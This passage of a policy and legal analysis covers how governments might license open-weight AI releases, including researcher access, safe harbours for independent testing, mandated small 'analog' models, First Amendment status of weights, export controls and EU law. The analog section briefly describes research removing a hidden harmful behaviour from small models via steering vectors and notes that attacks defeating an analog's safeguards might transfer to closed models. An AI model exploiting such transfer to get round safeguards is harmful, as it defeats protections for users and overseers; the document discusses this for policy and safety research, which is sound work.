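Structured access could replace some of what researchers lose when a regulator refuses to license an open-weight release. A company could let them run code on its servers, read activations and fine-tune a copy that stays there. It could also promise to keep old versions available for several years, although Michaelov and colleagues knew of no provider that reliably guaranteed this. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides the arrangements for outside evaluators into access to the model, information about it and time to test it. A university might learn less from three days of deep access than from three months of ordinary access.

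The main weakness is that someone has to choose the researchers. *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that a company may struggle to vet applicants, and that choosing people by their field of expertise can miss useful work that nobody anticipated. A company also has a reason to prefer researchers who are unlikely to embarrass it. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) described researchers who had to choose between waiting for unresponsive access programmes and risking their accounts by testing without permission. The brief examined companies' practices at the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and some of those practices may have improved since.

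Free credits for a company's service may also steer researchers towards its closed models. Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026), in *Open Science, Closed Models*, compared the funding acknowledged in 104,226 papers that cited AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud or API credits from companies were less likely to use open weights, and no more likely to use or build on a model. Papers that acknowledged hardware or supercomputer time were more likely both to build on models and to use open ones. Trišović and Sivaloganathan caution that these are associations, since researchers who already preferred closed models may have been the ones who applied for credits. A legislature that wanted to compensate academics for a refused licence would probably still do better to give them computing time than credits for a company's service.

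Legal protection (a "safe harbour") can help people who test hosted models without an invitation. Researchers who test ordinary software already have some protection, because many companies promise not to sue people who report flaws responsibly and the Justice Department has a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research. Stanford HAI found that AI safety researchers lacked anything comparable. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs reward programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe harbour that AI companies can adopt. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends protection against both lawsuits and account suspensions for researchers who disclose flaws responsibly and do not misuse confidential information, and notes that companies could offer this by contract now.

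A licensing law could require companies to offer researchers a safe harbour and a minimum amount of structured access as a condition of selling a frontier model. The safe harbour itself does not let anyone see activations or stop a company from changing or retiring the model. An independent body could choose the researchers. Academics would then gain access to closed models they cannot examine today, which might partly make up for losing some open ones.

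### The FRONTIER Act's exclusion for evaluation

The July text of the FRONTIER Act removes one obstacle to voluntary sharing, because giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment. The U.S. House of Representatives text does not define "evaluating". A university that tested whether a developer's model could help make a pathogen would clearly qualify. A group that traced how the model stores facts would probably qualify too, since it would be examining the model itself.

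Under this bill, the exclusion exempts A only from the transparency report. In a law that required approval before deployment, the same exclusion would matter much more, because A could share its weights with several universities while officials were still reviewing the model. The universities' results might help the officials decide.

The weights would still be nonpublic, so A's security plan would have to cover them, and a theft from a university's computers would be a critical safety incident. A might therefore share weights only with institutions that could guard them well, which would favour the richest universities. The exclusion also permits sharing but does not require it, so a company that prefers secrecy can keep its weights to itself.

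### Making small releases a duty

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that a company releasing a frontier model must also publish a small "analog" of it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, use the same training data and learn partly from the larger model's outputs. The company would publish its weights within one to three months under permissive copyright terms, after a security evaluation. Researchers could then develop safety methods on the analog, and the company could apply them to the full model.

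They estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of a frontier training budget:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Training (5,700 GPU-hours) | $70,053 |
| Distillation from the frontier model (1,000 GPU-hours) | $12,290 |
| Safety training (700 GPU-hours) | $8,603 |
| Hosting the weights for three years | $1,813 |

This estimate looks much too low if the analog has to use the same data. Suppose the company trained its main model on 15 trillion tokens, as the Apertus developers did. By the formula used earlier, training an 8-billion-parameter model on those tokens would take 7.2×10^23 FLOP, or about 500,000 hours on H100 chips running at 40% of their peak. At the estimate's price of $12.29 an hour, that would cost about $6 million. Eight billion parameters is the smallest analog the rule would allow for a model with 1.6 trillion. Even so, $6 million would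 be only 0.3% of what A spent on AI in three years, so cost is not a strong objection for large companies.

A better objection is that discoveries about a small model may not hold for a large one. Upadhyay and colleagues rely partly on experiments with steering vectors, which are adjustments to a model's activations that change its behaviour. In one, researchers removed a hidden harmful behaviour from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then transferred the adjustment to models with 1.5 and 3 billion, and the behaviour's rate fell from nearly 100% to below 5%. In another, adjustments found in models with 1 or 3 billion parameters worked in one with 8 billion. The largest jump in size was eightfold, but a frontier model would be 20 to 200 times larger than its analog. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale. One of them also worked on the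 first experiment, so independent replication would be useful.

The first experiment also weakens the case for a mandate because the 3-billion-parameter model came from a different family. If safety methods transfer between unrelated models, researchers can already develop them on Qwen or Olmo. The mandate would add most if transfer worked much better within a family, which these results do not show. Transfer could also help attackers, since a method that defeats the analog's safeguards might work on the closed model. The proposed security evaluation could catch known attacks but not those invented after publication.

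### Trading releases for antitrust protection

Under the Manhattan Institute's October 2026 proposal, companies would earn antitrust protection by regularly releasing open models that had passed a risk evaluation. The proposal's main purpose is to compete with Chinese models. American open releases are currently voluntary one-offs, so a predictable schedule would also help academics, who could plan a four-year doctorate around expected releases.

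The Institute admits that the range of suitable models is narrow, because they must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and no threat to the company's intellectual property. The last condition conflicts with the purpose of the antitrust protection, which is to let leading companies cooperate to prevent distillation. They keep even their older models closed partly because they fear it. Under the bargain, they would have to publish weights that a competitor could distil without opening an account. A company might decide that the protection was not worth that risk, and because the bargain is voluntary, researchers would then get nothing.

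Antitrust law also protects researchers as customers. If the antitrust exemption were too broad, companies that began by sharing information about hackers might later agree on prices or agree to limit outsiders' access. Congress could restrict the exemption to specified security work and have officials supervise the companies' meetings.

Copyright terms would also matter, because weights that researchers could download but not modify or redistribute would be much less useful for repeating experiments. The bargain should therefore specify the terms. According to the Institute, 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones.

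Congress would also have to decide what to require of a company whose model failed the risk evaluation. If it required nothing, the company could keep its antitrust protection for years without publishing anything. Requiring the company to publish an older or smaller model instead would give researchers something to examine without weakening the safety test.

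## Can a government lawfully require a licence to publish weights?

Consortium B would not need an exemption if the courts held that the government had no right to review its weights. In the United States, B would rely on the First Amendment, which bars federal and state governments from abridging freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of a prior restraint, a rule or order that blocks communication before it happens. The victim of a libel can sue after publication, but the public never sees what a censor has blocked, so it can't judge whether the censor was right.

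A licence to publish weights raises this problem directly, because the developer needs official permission before sharing a file with the public. A licence to sell hosted access looks more like an ordinary business licence, since the company keeps the file and sells a service, but it could still be challenged. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold 2026), an advocacy paper from TechFreedom, argues that Americans have a right to receive AI outputs and that a company's choices about training data and guardrails are protected editorial decisions, which would make a chatbot licence a restraint on speech too.

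### What a lawful scheme would need

In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) find that licensing the release of AI models is broadly defensible. Both work for organisations concerned with AI risk, and Scher's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. They distinguish an outright ban on communicating something, which lawyers call a classic prior restraint, from a licensing scheme, which allows people to communicate it if officials agree.

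An outright ban on publication is almost always unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The usual test comes from one of the opinions in that case, which said that publication must surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage for a ban to stand. In 1979 a federal court in Wisconsin did stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court reviewed the order.

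A licensing scheme can be lawful if it has four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to the courts, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. If weights count as speech, several of the proposed laws would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The S.5616 process could last about 280 days without reaching a court, although general administrative law might let Company A sue anyway. In a 1971 case about imported obscene pictures, the Supreme Court gave officials 14 days to go to court and the court 60 days to decide. Officials reviewing a frontier model could reasonably ask for more than those 74 days, but probably not four times as many.

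A court would probably also require a firm deadline for approvals under the MONITOR Act. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are more likely to be upheld because they come with a quick hearing.

The safeguards also protect against a licensing authority that pursues goals other than safety. The Center for American Progress worries that the Trump administration, which has issued an order against "woke AI", could secretly require changes to a model's outputs before allowing its release. A developer that needed approval quickly might comply without telling anyone.

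Mark and Scher expect more trouble from administrative law than from the First Amendment. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance, so the Commerce Department probably couldn't create a general licence by reading an old statute broadly. Even with a new statute, writing regulations could take longer than developing a new generation of models.

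### Are weights speech?

The safeguards matter only if the First Amendment covers weights. The argument that it does comes from disputes over encryption in the 1990s, when exporting encryption software required a licence and posting it online could count as export. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, but the government refused permission for both. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 because cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to express scientific ideas. The opinion in *Bernstein* is influential but not binding, because the court later withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government settled before they did.

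In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Corley* (2001), the court accepted that the code of a program for unlocking encrypted DVDs was speech when one programmer sent it to another, but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did.

Machine-learning researchers also exchange weights to learn from each other's work, and some publish detailed studies of what particular weights do. If something qualifies for protection because specialists use it to share ideas about it, as the *Junger* court reasoned, weights have a fair claim.

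Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, rejects that premise. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr: handing someone a new padlock is the best way to explain it, but that does not make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein would instead ask what people mainly use a thing for, and they mainly use weights to make a computer run a model. Weights are also billions of numbers that even a skilled engineer cannot read, except by running the model or analysing it with other software. His argument is the stronger one for most releases, but it depends heavily on what counts as the main use, and interpretability researchers study the weights themselves, a use he treats as exceptional.

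Mark and Scher agree with him and compare weights to object code, the machine-readable version of a program. The comparison is sensible, but it does not settle the question. They say the *Bernstein* court declined to protect object code, but the court expressed no opinion on it because nobody had given it evidence of expressive uses. The *Corley* court presumed that object code was covered when one programmer sent it to another.

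### The Third Circuit's 2026 ruling

The most relevant recent decision is *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026), from the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. New Jersey had made it a crime to give unlicensed residents computer files that can program a 3D printer to make a firearm, and a company that publishes such files sued. The court held that the First Amendment covers code only if the particular use of it communicates ideas, and does not cover purely functional code. The company lost because its complaint did not explain what its files expressed or how people used them, so the court never reached the question of prior restraint.

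| Decision | When the First Amendment covers code | What that suggests for weights |
|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1999, withdrawn) | When specialists use source code to express ideas | Unclear, since weights are not source code |
| *Junger* (2000) | Source code in general | Covered, if a court extends the reasoning |
| *Corley* (2001) | When one programmer communicates with another | Perhaps covered, but the government can regulate what they do |
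| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | When the facts show an expressive use | Depends on who publishes them, for whom and why |

Under the Third Circuit's approach, A and B might get different answers for very similar files. A publishes weights mostly so that people can run its model, which is a functional use. B could show that it published its weights with a paper so that other scientists could check its claims and study how the model works. But anyone could also run B's weights on their own computer, and the court warned that being able to teach people something is not enough, since robbing a bank also teaches people how to rob one.

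The Third Circuit's ruling binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands. *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026) reports that the court refused to rehear the case in April. In an August petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more", and argued that the appeals courts now disagree. A Supreme Court ruling on that question would matter a great deal for weights, even if the justices never mentioned AI.

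Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A developer might publish weights to protest AI regulation, and that release would carry a message, though the government could still restrict it for an important reason unrelated to the message. Users may also have a right to run models, just as the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because nobody reads its object code. He adds that most users reach models through hosted services and do not need the weights. If the users' right is the one that matters, closing a popular chatbot would interfere with speech more than refusing a licence to publish weights, which reverses the usual assumption about which licence is easier to defend.

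### How much the government would have to prove

If the First Amendment covers weights, the government can still restrict them for a good enough reason. Courts apply strict scrutiny to rules that target particular subjects or views. These rules must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny, an easier test, to content-neutral rules, such as a limit on concert volume. These rules must have a substantial connection to an important interest.

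*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues for the position in its title. Mark and Scher think a court might rule either way. A test for whether a model will explain how to make a pathogen is partly a test of its output, so it may count as targeting content. But courts have repeatedly upheld rules on what software does. In 2008 a federal court in Arizona let the government prosecute an engineer for illegally exporting nuclear reactor simulation software, despite his argument that code is speech.

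Mark and Scher think a licence could pass even strict scrutiny. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist groups, without requiring proof that the groups were planning an imminent attack on the United States. The case shows that the government can act against future harm, but the comparison with publishing weights is weak. The ban covered help given directly to known groups, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently, whereas a developer that publishes weights is not working with anyone in particular.

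Tailoring would be harder for the government to prove. If an equally capable Chinese model were already available to download, A could argue that refusing its licence protected nobody. Nobel and colleagues point out that earlier American restrictions on open software targeted narrow functions, such as strong encryption. A frontier model has thousands of harmless uses and a few dangerous ones, so refusing a licence blocks much more. A licence based on demonstrated dangerous capability would be easier to defend than one based only on training compute, because the government could show the court the danger it wanted to prevent.

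### Does academic freedom protect the weights?

Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment will protect AI research in universities more strongly than a model release. They also conclude that if the government classified AI research as secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons, enforcing this against publication would be a classic prior restraint. The government would need evidence of what AI could do comparable to the evidence it had about the hydrogen bomb when it went to court against *The Progressive*. The Gladstone plan's controls on publishing research into more efficient training would probably face the same test.

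B therefore has a fairly strong claim to publish its paper and the training code its researchers wrote. Its claim to publish the weights is weaker, because Mark and Scher's analysis treats weights as unprotected machine instructions, whoever publishes them. They also say that a licensing scheme must cover academic models to screen all powerful ones. B's best reply is that the weights are part of a scientific result and that nobody can properly check the result without them. A court would probably take this argument seriously but ask whether B could instead let other researchers examine the model on the consortium's machines.

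Academic freedom also gives B little protection against a requirement to get a licence before training. The requirement restricts an experiment before there is anything to publish, and governments already restrict experiments on pathogens and human volunteers. A judge might decide differently if officials refused permission because they disliked B's research question.

### Export controls

American export controls already require licences for some technology, but two exclusions matter to universities. The Export Administration Regulations do not apply to most published technology and software, meaning material made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. They also exclude the products of fundamental research, roughly research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and on which they have accepted no secrecy for commercial or national security reasons. Harvard Law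 Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the exclusion for published material as a way of writing First Amendment values into the regulations.

The January 2025 export rule also did not restrict published weights. Since the government rescinded it in May 2025, no entry on the control list has covered weights as such. This is partly why the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 through a letter addressed to one company.

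The letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could use the models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). This requirement could cover people inside the United States because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there as an export to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign for this purpose, but most overseas students and many postdoctoral researchers do.

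Harvard Law Review doubts that typing questions into a chatbot gives anyone the underlying technology, since the user never sees the weights. Access to the weights themselves probably does, so a university could be more exposed than a company's customers. If 10 of B's 25 researchers are on visas and Commerce sends B a similar letter about its unpublished model, those ten might have to stop work until they have licences.

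The fundamental-research exclusion could protect them, as long as B intended to publish. But a law that made B keep its weights secret during a compulsory review might count as a restriction on publication. B could then lose the exclusion during the review because it was complying with a different licensing law. Congress could prevent this by stating that a pending review does not change the status of the research.

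B could also argue that weights resemble object code, and the regulations do not treat giving object code to a foreign national in the United States as an export. The government would therefore want to treat weights as similar to object code when it defended a licence under the First Amendment, but not when it applied export controls to B's students. It could hold both positions, since the two bodies of law apply different tests, but B's lawyers would certainly point out the tension.

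No court has decided whether the June letter was lawful. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority plausible, while Harvard Law Review called it novel and uncertain. A legal technology company sued, then dropped its case after Anthropic's customers regained access, according to a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented the company (*Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The head of the export control agency told Congress in July that such a letter needs no review by other agencies (S&P Global, 2026). A university could therefore receive one with very little warning.

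Under current regulations, publishing the weights would take them outside export controls. Commerce might try to stop B by sending the letter before the release, arguing that the exclusion applies only to weights that are already public. It could also narrow the exclusion by amending the regulation. Either step would revive the dispute in *Bernstein*, in which an academic needed an export licence to publish.

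### Europe

Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint" and requires respect for academic freedom. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice, ruling against a Hungarian law on foreign universities, described academic freedom as including the distribution of knowledge. But European law has no strong presumption against prior restraints. Under Article 52, governments can limit Charter rights by law if the limit is proportionate, serves a genuine public interest and leaves the essence of the right intact.

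A court applying that test would focus more on whether the licence was stricter than necessary than on whether weights are speech. A 90-day review of B's model would be fairly easy to justify if officials had evidence of danger. An indefinite refusal would be harder to justify if a staged release could address the same risk, or if officials had never tested the model. The Charter binds national governments only when they implement EU law, so courts might instead judge a purely national licence under the country's own constitution, such as Germany's, which separately guarantees freedom of research.
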